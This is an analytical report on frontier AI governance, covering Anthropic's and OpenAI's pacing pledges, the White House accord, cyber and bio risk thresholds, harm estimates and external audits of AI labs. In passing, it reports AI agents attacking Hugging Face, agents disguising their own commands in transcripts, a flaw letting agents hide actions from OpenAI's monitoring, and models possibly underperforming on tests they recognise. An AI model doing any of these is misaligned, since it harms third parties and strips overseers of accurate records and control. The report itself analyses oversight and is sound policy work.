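In June, Amodei's company set out the terms for a joint pause. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the improvement of their models, and that investment in safety was no longer enough. He was convinced partly by how much faster AI had been advancing since about the summer. He also promised to admit embedded evaluators, the part of the plan that did not require anyone to slow down, and Altman soon matched that promise.

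On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's preferred term for artificial intelligence). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team and an outside auditor check the controls, and have a board committee oversee the whole arrangement. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

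The accord is voluntary, and none of these measures limits how fast a company may develop new models. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. xAI and Meta did sign, although they have said much less about pacing than Anthropic or OpenAI.

Anthropic announced its largest voluntary steps on 30 November. It had delayed the start of *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its security and alignment by then. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000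 security problems in its internal systems.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and related work, and that more than 100 others were to follow. The company began requiring specially restricted computers for its most sensitive models. Smaller-scale research and development continued throughout.

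Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. It will also test a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but it may use it for safety and security work. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long.

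Under its two-column policy, Anthropic accepts a short waiting period on its own and asks all developers to accept a much longer one. The gap of 46 to 76 days is a rough measure of the extra delay that Anthropic is unwilling, at least for now, to accept unless its competitors do too.

OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. It wants developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to raise those limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI argues from its own experience that without shared standards, a laboratory that slows down cannot know whether others are doing the same. But Diario TI notes that OpenAI did not say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the agreement.

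The two companies had partly swapped positions since June, though both still said that no developer should have to act alone. Anthropic, which had first favored an agreement between laboratories, now wanted a law that would let public authorities block training or release. OpenAI had earlier insisted that governments must decide, but now proposed standards that developers would agree among themselves, with no specific role for governments.

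### A reason or an excuse?

Critics object when a company uses competition to excuse conduct it has chosen, though few deny that restraint puts a company at a disadvantage against its competitors. Much of their anger concerns Anthropic's change of policy in February.

Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, has defended it. By Mowshowitz's summary, Karnofsky thinks making specific commitments was a mistake and aspirational goals are better. Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made those commitments. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. On this view, people had thought the old policy was much more binding than it was.

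There is a good practical argument for this position. A company that writes detailed rules years in advance may have to work on safeguards that turn out not to matter. A goal that Anthropic can reach may also put more useful pressure on its staff than a rule that everyone expects it to abandon.

Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it broke the old rule. But he points out that people had relied on the promise when making important decisions, and that withdrawing it, whatever its exact wording, will make them less willing to trust the next one. He describes the new policy as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time, so outsiders have to trust the company.

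When a company drops a promise because competition has become fierce, its rivals learn that its promises may fail just when they would need to rely on them. Anthropic's change may therefore have made it harder to achieve the coordination that the company calls for.

The timing also weakens Anthropic's case. Anthropic justified the change by describing a situation where a careful developer pauses while careless ones set the pace, but it conceded that this had not yet happened. It could have kept the promise to pause and added an exception for that situation, much as OpenAI had done the year before. The collective-action argument supports such an exception, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic had to give up the general rule before that situation arose.

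Mowshowitz also passes on an objection from aysja, a writer on the forum LessWrong, about Anthropic's difficulty in measuring its models. If the company doesn't trust itself to recognise the capabilities that might trigger a pause, a pause is hard to justify to shareholders and rivals, but Anthropic may also cross a dangerous threshold without knowing.

Criticism of Anthropic sharpened as it prepared to sell shares to the public. On 18 November 2026, the day before trading began, the Future of Life Institute published a statement in which prominent figures condemned Anthropic for pursuing recursive self-improvement and demanded limits on its political influence. The signatories included a co-founder of xAI, a co-founder of Hugging Face, the author Steven Pinker and the institute's chair, Max Tegmark. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*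 (2026), Tegmark accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improving AI was their competitive advantage.

That account of what Anthropic tells investors is Tegmark's own. The company's prospectus provides firmer but mixed evidence. In it, Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. It also disclosed in October that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. As Tech Trenches observes, Anthropic presented the same delay to investors as a risk and later to the public as leadership. But a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, which is a good reason to believe that Anthropic did postpone something.

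Outsiders can't check much more than that. They never saw the training run's original date, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to begin the run. It also decides which research counts as safety work during the 14-day wait. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic's existing business hardly suffered, since the company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models ten days before its shares began trading.

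This criticism is fair, but the word "excuse" does not fit everything Anthropic has done. In June it set a condition for pausing that a single unwilling laboratory could have kept from being met. In November it slowed down without that condition. It also asked for a law that would let an authority stop Anthropic's training runs, and for a waiting period several times longer than the one it had adopted. A company that only wanted a reason to continue would take a risk by asking for such a law, unless it expected Congress to refuse or thought the rules would hurt its rivals more.

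The February decision looks much more like an excuse than the November proposals do, because in February Anthropic used the behaviour of others to release itself from a duty, whereas in November it used the same argument to ask for a duty that would bind everyone, including itself. Its motives will be easier to judge from whether it still supports such a law once a specific bill would cost it money than from any essay.

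### Does a careful developer have to stay at the frontier?

The dispute goes back to Anthropic's founding belief that the world is safer with a careful company among the leaders. Amodei argues that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, because its safety techniques spread, its practices attract the best staff, and its reports help the public understand the risks. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that the "Race to the Top" still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

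Mowshowitz uses this admission to argue that a company able to raise standards from second place does not need to push the frontier forward. He also thinks that even Anthropic's best practice falls far short of what powerful AI requires. If he is right, Anthropic is leading other companies towards an inadequate standard, and its progress is also making them hurry.

Anthropic's history supports his point about influence. When Anthropic published the first framework in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was generally considered the strongest model, yet OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic's example within months. Recruits also had reasons to prefer Anthropic then. Anthropic was much stronger when it promised embedded evaluators, and OpenAI matched that promise faster, but one quick response is weak evidence that Anthropic's stronger position was the reason.

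Some benefits require a very capable model. Anthropic could give defenders early access to Mythos Preview only because the model was unusually good at finding software flaws. If a careless company had been the only one with such a model, defenders might have had no warning. But OpenAI had a comparable model in the same month, so the world did not depend on Anthropic alone, and a company slightly behind the leader could have given defenders much of the same help.

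Some dangerous behaviour appears only in the most advanced models, so safety researchers who cannot use those models may miss it. But they do not necessarily have to build the models themselves. METR has studied models at both Anthropic and OpenAI from the outside. Its access depends on what those companies allow, so outside research can fully replace developers' own only if someone can require the companies to grant access.

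In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further and urged staff who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. His appeal relies on the same pressure as Amodei's recruiting method. If companies change their practices because they fear losing talented candidates to Anthropic, they may also change if those people refuse to work for any of them. The danger is that only the most careful employees would refuse. The companies would then lose the people most likely to object to a reckless decision, and less worried colleagues would take their jobs.

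To justify staying, a careful developer therefore has to do more good through its example, research and warnings than it does harm by adding to the race. In Li Gan's illustrative scenario with three laboratories, one laboratory's near-halt lowers the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points. A laboratory that used this scenario to defend staying in the race would have to show that its example, research and warnings lower the risk by more than that. Nobody has measured such an effect, and the companies that claim it have an interest in believing it is large.

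## Can companies agree on when a capability is too dangerous?

A company that wants rules for all AI developers has to define when those rules apply. Otherwise, two developers with equally dangerous models can both keep their promises while one adds heavy safeguards and the other adds none.

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, which is the closest thing to a joint promise. According to the UK Government, which hosted the summit with South Korea, each company promised to publish a framework defining when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them. In the most extreme cases, each promised not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below that level. Four more companies joined later.

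The law firm Freshfields explains in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* that each company decides for itself what is intolerable. The signatories therefore agreed to set thresholds but did not agree on a common one. Their frameworks were due by early 2025, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had still not published one in December 2025. These include Mistral AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), the developer of the open-weight model that built attacks on Firefox.

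METR also compared the twelve policies that companies had published by then, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All twelve describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. The eight include Anthropic's, but two months later the company dropped its promise to pause. Only seven commit the company to bringing out a model's full abilities during testing, which matters because almost any model can fall below a threshold if it is tested with little effort.

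Companies that name the same danger often describe it differently. For biological weapons, the Emirati company G42 worries about a model helping someone with only introductory biology, while one of Microsoft's risk levels refers to a person with a science or engineering education. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI.

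### Three companies' cyber thresholds

Anterola and colleagues compared the cyberattack thresholds of three leading developers in July 2026:

| Company | What calls for stronger safeguards |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| OpenAI, High | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automating the discovery and use of valuable security flaws |
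| OpenAI, Critical | Finding unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and building working attacks on them without human help, or carrying out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |

Google DeepMind's threshold concerns harm, whereas OpenAI's concern what a model can do. Testers can check in a laboratory whether a model finds a flaw unaided, but not how much harm criminals would do with the model, because that also depends on who gets access and how well the victims defend themselves. Anterola and colleagues think Google DeepMind's threshold and OpenAI's High level describe roughly the same danger, but a model could reach one without reaching the other.

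Anthropic's earlier policy described dangerous cyber abilities without settling the threshold or the safeguards, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. Two months later, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and therefore added safeguards and started a programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack, but triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy.

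Anterola and colleagues present this as a gap that a common threshold would close. However, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, a tighter restriction than OpenAI's. A company can be careful without a threshold, but if it decides not to be, outsiders have no rule to hold it to.

The companies agree less about more dangerous models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. Google DeepMind and Anthropic had no equivalent level in the policies that Anterola and colleagues compared, so a rival with the same model would not have had the same duty.

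The policies also keep changing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework because models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds mostly set in 2023. Google DeepMind has added "Tracked Capability Levels", which call for assessment and protection before a model reaches a critical level, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

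### Putting a price on an attack

Anterola and colleagues compare such different thresholds by converting them into the expected harm that AI adds in a year, using the earlier calculation (attempts × chance of success × harm per success, minus the harm without AI). One of their examples is ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand money.

Without AI, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% chance of success and $4 million of harm per success, which comes to $100 billion of harm a year. They assume a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add 10% more attempts, and that 60% of these would succeed. The added harm would therefore be $12 billion a year (5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million).

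This counts only the extra attempts. If the criminals behind the original 50,000 attempts also used the model and succeeded 60% of the time, total harm would be $132 billion, and AI would have added $32 billion.

The $12 billion assumes that anyone can use the model through the developer's service. Other kinds of release change the result:

| Kind of release | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
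|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $24 billion |
| Public service | 1 | $12 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | 0.55 | $6.6 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.009 | $0.1 billion |
| Use inside the company only | About 0 | About 0 |

Few of these numbers come from measurements. The 60% comes from Mythos Preview's 6 successes in 10 attempts at The Last Ones, but that network has no defenders, so real companies may be harder to attack. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiply estimated success rates for each phase of an attack, they get 8.4%, which would reduce the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. They don't resolve the difference between the two estimates. The 10% and the exposure factors are their own assumptions. They also chose the baseline figures for ten kinds of cyberattack so that the total harm would match an outside estimate of $500 billion a year for global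 cybercrime.

The $500 billion estimate is uncertain, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It is based on British and American surveys of victims, scaled up to the world, and on cybersecurity spending, so it includes the cost of defence as well as the damage from attacks. People reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, but that figure is much too low for global harm because the FBI counts only the complaints it receives. Every result scales with the baseline, so using the FBI's figure would reduce the $12 billion to about $0.4 billion.

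Public access to a model like Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion across all ten kinds of attack. To bring this below $1 billion, a reference point from California law, safeguards would have to cut attackers' exposure to about 1.5% of what public access gives them. An auditor could use that 1.5% as a target, though nobody has shown that any company's checks on customers achieve it.

Nearly three quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from less sophisticated crime, such as phishing. The total would still be about $50 billion for a model that never completed The Last Ones, so these estimates are little help in deciding what level of hacking ability is too dangerous.

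Anterola and colleagues therefore base their proposed threshold on a test. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model completes The Last Ones within a fixed computing budget, which no model had done before 2026. To prevent a single lucky run from triggering this requirement, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the method they specify, a single success is enough to put the lower end above zero. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives an interval of roughly 0.3% to 45%.

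Kimi K3 succeeded one time in ten in AISI's July tests, so it would probably cross this threshold, and its weights are already public. Several closed models have also completed the network. The threshold is easy to check, but it no longer separates the most dangerous models from the rest. Anterola and colleagues want further thresholds for models that find flaws by themselves and models that can break into well-defended targets.

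### Why biological weapons have no number yet

In their written policies, the companies agree most about biological weapons. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have a threshold for significant help to people with modest skills or resources, and Anthropic and OpenAI specify known weapons. Yet Anterola and colleagues could not express this threshold as a number. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can tell from experience how many people would try one, how often they would succeed, or how many victims would die. Data on real attacks can correct a wrong estimate of cybercrime, but there is no comparable record of biological attacks.

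No test that the companies all accept covers every stage of a biological attack, from planning to release, and an attacker has to succeed at all of them. The best models already do so well on planning questions that a higher score means little. On a test of practical virology knowledge, they score about 52%, compared with 22% for experts. But some of the hardest stages also need materials and laboratory skill.

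In Anthropic's own trials, participants using Claude Opus 4 wrote laboratory plans that scored 1.82 times as high as plans written without it. With Opus 4.5, the figure was 1.97, just below Anthropic's warning level of 2. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small, and a model that recognises a test may perform worse on purpose, so even the direction of the trend is unclear.

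Anthropic's announcement of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) uses the term "zone of ambiguity" for cases where tests show neither that risk is low nor that it is high. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have added safeguards in such a case. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biology without definitive evidence.

OpenAI was in a similar position with hacking. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. About three weeks later, it concluded that the model was Critical. A company can reasonably add safeguards because it can't rule out a danger, but it needs clearer evidence to justify imposing them on its rivals.

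A laboratory trial that Anthropic supported shows how hard the ambiguity is to remove. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

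For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory. Their five tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a type of virus common in gene therapy. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions for reaching them.

Four people completed the three core tasks with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%), so the study's main measure gave no evidence that AI helped. But the AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and did better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, but even that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in an analysis they chose afterwards, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible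 range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

That range runs from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial is poor evidence that the models were either harmless or dangerous. The participants were novices, so the results also don't apply to the higher threshold, which concerns expert teams.

Computer-based tests are quicker than laboratory trials, but their results depend heavily on how they are set up. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the researchers gave novices the key published paper for a long virology problem. They note that this probably left less for an AI model to add.

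### Measuring the speed of progress

Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold for automated AI R&D based on how fast AI improves. They do not estimate harm, because nothing like automated AI R&D has happened before. A model would cross the threshold if it made AI progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months.

The fivefold speed comes from OpenAI's threshold, which requires it to last "several months". Anthropic's test requires double the normal rate, which Anterola and colleagues interpret as lasting a year. If "several" means three, both tests require 12 months of extra progress. A year at double speed produces 24 months of progress in 12, and three months at five times the normal speed produces 15 months of progress in three.

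The Epoch Capabilities Index measures progress by combining many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's version of the index, the company's best score rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days before Mythos Preview came out. That is a rate of about 44 points a year, compared with about 16 before, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast, well short of five times.

But it was well over double. If Anthropic kept up that speed for a year, it would gain about 1.7 years of extra progress. That is more than its own test requires, but the company would never cross the proposed common threshold. The two tests match only if the acceleration is brief and large. Steady progress at three times the old speed would leave everyone much less time to prepare, but it would not cross the common threshold however long it lasted.

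An index also can't show why progress has sped up. Anthropic's test requires that automation plausibly explains much of the acceleration, and deciding whether it does takes judgement. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress may justify more safety work whatever its cause.

Anthropic has revised its test twice since February 2026, in April and July. The July change concerned AI tools that only make up for a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without AI, and AI brings it back to normal. This counts as doubling under the April wording, which compared the pace with what Anthropic would expect without AI. The July wording also requires the pace to be double the fastest sustained pace Anthropic saw before AI contributed much, so the model does not cross the threshold.

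Anthropic had a good reason for this change, because the threshold is meant to catch progress that feeds on itself, and progress at a steady pace may just continue at that pace. But the change also made the threshold harder to cross when Anthropic was getting close to it. Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later, so it did not use the new wording to escape its duties. Still, a common threshold would prevent a company from changing its test on its own.

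### A fixed line or a reasoned argument

Because tests go out of date quickly, Anthropic no longer specifies in advance which results would show that a model has crossed a threshold. At each threshold, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Similarly, OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has introduced *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

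A developer's argument about a model's risks can include evidence that nobody foresaw, such as signs that the model knew it was taking a test. But the developer knows far more about the model than the argument's readers do. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It wants third parties to judge these arguments, and common rules about evidence would help them. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's call for standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence".

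A fixed threshold is easier to check and to compare across companies. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* likens thresholds for AI to the number of hot days that defines a heatwave. Such a number is partly arbitrary, but people can plan around it. But developers can game a fixed test by training their models for it. If a threshold is based on the speed of progress, a company could also delay a release to make its progress look slower.

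It makes sense to use a fixed test to decide when a developer must argue that it should be allowed to go ahead, and to use the strength of that argument to decide whether it may. A false alarm would then mean a report and some delay for the developer, so the test could be fairly crude, which matters because none of the available tests is precise. The arrangement would still fail if whoever judged the arguments accepted weak ones.

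### A floor that could become a ceiling

Anterola and colleagues want common thresholds to be a floor, leaving each company free to set stricter ones. But companies might treat the floor as sufficient. If an industry agreement set the threshold for automated AI R&D at five times the normal speed, Anthropic would find it harder to explain to investors why it adds safeguards when R&D reaches twice the normal speed. Anterola and colleagues increase this risk by deliberately choosing the least demanding of the companies' thresholds so that all of them could accept it.

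A low floor would still help with companies that have no thresholds at all, including three of the twelve in METR's comparison, but it could increase the total risk if more careful companies relaxed. In the earlier example of five developers, one careless developer has a 6% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe and four careful ones have a 1% chance each, so the total risk is 9.7%. If a common floor halves the careless developer's risk to 3% and the others stay as careful as before, the total falls to 6.8%. If the others instead relax and their risks rise to 2% each, the total rises to 10.5%.

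Companies could reduce this danger by agreeing on a test before they agree on a threshold. For example, each developer could publish its models' results on The Last Ones and the result at which it adds safeguards. Rivals, customers and staff could then see if a careful company lowered its own standard to the common minimum.

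## How can outsiders check what a developer is doing?

Even if developers published their test results and thresholds, their rivals would have to decide whether to believe them. A developer willing to be careful if its rivals are careful too needs more than their word, because a company that gains from racing can easily claim to be holding back.

Rivals could get better evidence from an *external audit*, in which a body the developer does not control examines its models, safeguards or conduct. An auditor can see things that a company would never show a competitor and pass on only the conclusion. Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key step in making any promise to pace development verifiable.

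### Four things to audit

The most familiar kind of audit examines a finished model for what it can do and whether its filters work. This misses models that a company uses only internally. For example, about 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI said it never intended to release, according to METR. An audit of internal models and training would cover such a model, and could also show how fast the company is progressing.

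Auditors can also examine security, meaning how easily someone could steal the model's weights or tamper with training. Finally, they can check whether the company complied with its own policy. Anthropic commissions a compliance review about once a year and limits it to procedure, so a company could pass such a review by following a weak policy exactly.

A company can do well in one of these areas and badly in another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for cases where auditors are right about the part they examined but wrong about the company. A public model may be safe while an internal tool has much wider permissions, or the company may loosen a filter the week after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge the company as a whole. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research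 Institute, and several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These three organizations assess AI developers, so they have an interest in the demand for audits.

### Published reports and tests before release

Outsiders have the least access when they can read only what a developer publishes. Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction in its public Risk Reports and tries to give a brief reason for each. A reader can find weak arguments in these reports but can't check whether the company ran its tests as described or left out a bad result.

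Testing before release gives outsiders access to the model itself, usually for a short time. METR's *Updates* include summaries of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Governments run tests too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how American government testers had early access to ChatGPT Agent, attacked the released version, and found two security flaws. They first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but when they combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time.

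This kind of testing has its own dangers, because testers often weaken a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had acted beyond the intended limits of tests at two of its outside partners. METR argued in January 2025 that tests before release are not an adequate way to manage risk, because a model can be dangerous inside the company before the public uses it.

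### Reviews of the unredacted report

Anthropic also lets outsiders read its Risk Reports with few or no redactions and publish their opinion. Its policy requires a full review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI R&D and the public version omits information a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. Anthropic's own leaders and trustees judge whether both conditions hold, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at any time.

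Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and the Trust must approve them. The reviewers need experience with dangerous capabilities and with how tests can mislead. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there, and their income and reputation must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. They receive the report within a week of when Anthropic's board does and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic may withhold material from them only to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They must keep confidential information secret, but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the redactions or of how Anthropic treated them.

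In these reviews, outsiders can disagree with the developer. In May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI R&D. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size, its coarse questions and the way it framed them.

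Even a reviewer with the full report has only the company's own account. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February report drew heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including internal tests and monitoring. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company. In an earlier pilot, METR (2025) received internal documents and interviewed key employees. Such access gives a reviewer some chance of noticing when a company's practice differs from its report.

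### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's September proposal would embed evaluators inside a company, so they would not have to wait for a report. They would check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The precedent is banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks to find problems before they hurt the public. Altman called Amodei's proposal a "great idea" when he promised to match it.

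CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic became more open during negotiations. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams.

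Anthropic's staff may talk to METR, an outside nonprofit, as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture remain off limits. METR has since published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research in October. A rival would need this kind of information before agreeing to slow down.

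METR is the only evaluator with this much access. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's Risk Report, still needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering them, depending on the assessment, unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and discussions with researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

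| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can't block publication, but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would notice | Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
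| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Covers one training run, much less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce can't publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

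Mowshowitz thinks the evaluators are good and that their work, which OpenAI allowed voluntarily, is valuable, but he finds their access far below an employee's. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the team and can choose which staff they speak to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and its assessors may get broader access later, but Altman has not yet kept his promise of employee-like access.

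Even limited access of this kind can reveal flaws. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to test the software that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. OpenAI escorted them and provided devices that never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The public got only a broad summary of the 61 pages that OpenAI received. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

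Anthropic's arrangement is stronger but small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell argues that the comparison with banks counts against Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of examined practice. Six people with an employee's access also receive the large volume of documents an employee does, and may spend most of their time trying to keep up.

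### Six days at OpenAI

METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face shows what outsiders can learn when a company invites them in after an accident. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They had agreed on seven questions. Six resembled ones METR had already proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI also chose the period to examine, 26 June to 13 July.

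The first visit lasted only two days. The investigators worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. When they reported gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a much wider selection, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also received 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

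The additional access let the outside reviewers correct a misreading and test how complete their evidence was. They had at first taken "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, but on the third visit they learned that it was a name, usually for an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. To test completeness, they picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

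They established which models took part and how the agents organised themselves. They also found that agents had disguised some of their own commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts. All the disguises they saw were small experiments, but future auditors will have to consider that a model may have falsified the records.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly or question the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. METR had said in July that an investigation covering root causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. The inquiry therefore explains what the agents did much better than it explains how OpenAI came to have agents that would do it.

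There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the attacking agents had run on the same model. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, missed data, and sometimes adopted the attackers' point of view. One agent's summary of an attempt to slip malicious code into a Hugging Face project did not make clear that the code was malicious. METR found no sign that the analysis agents had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

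OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. METR says that, apart from redactions it describes, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its findings, and its openness about this concern counts in its favour. But investigators who depend on being invited back have a reason to soften their criticism.

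### How much an audit can prove

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how far to trust a result. They say their cost estimates are highly uncertain.

| Level | Length | What auditors can find | What they can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, obvious failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
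| 2, moderate | Months | Sloppy practice, test results chosen to look good | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million a year |
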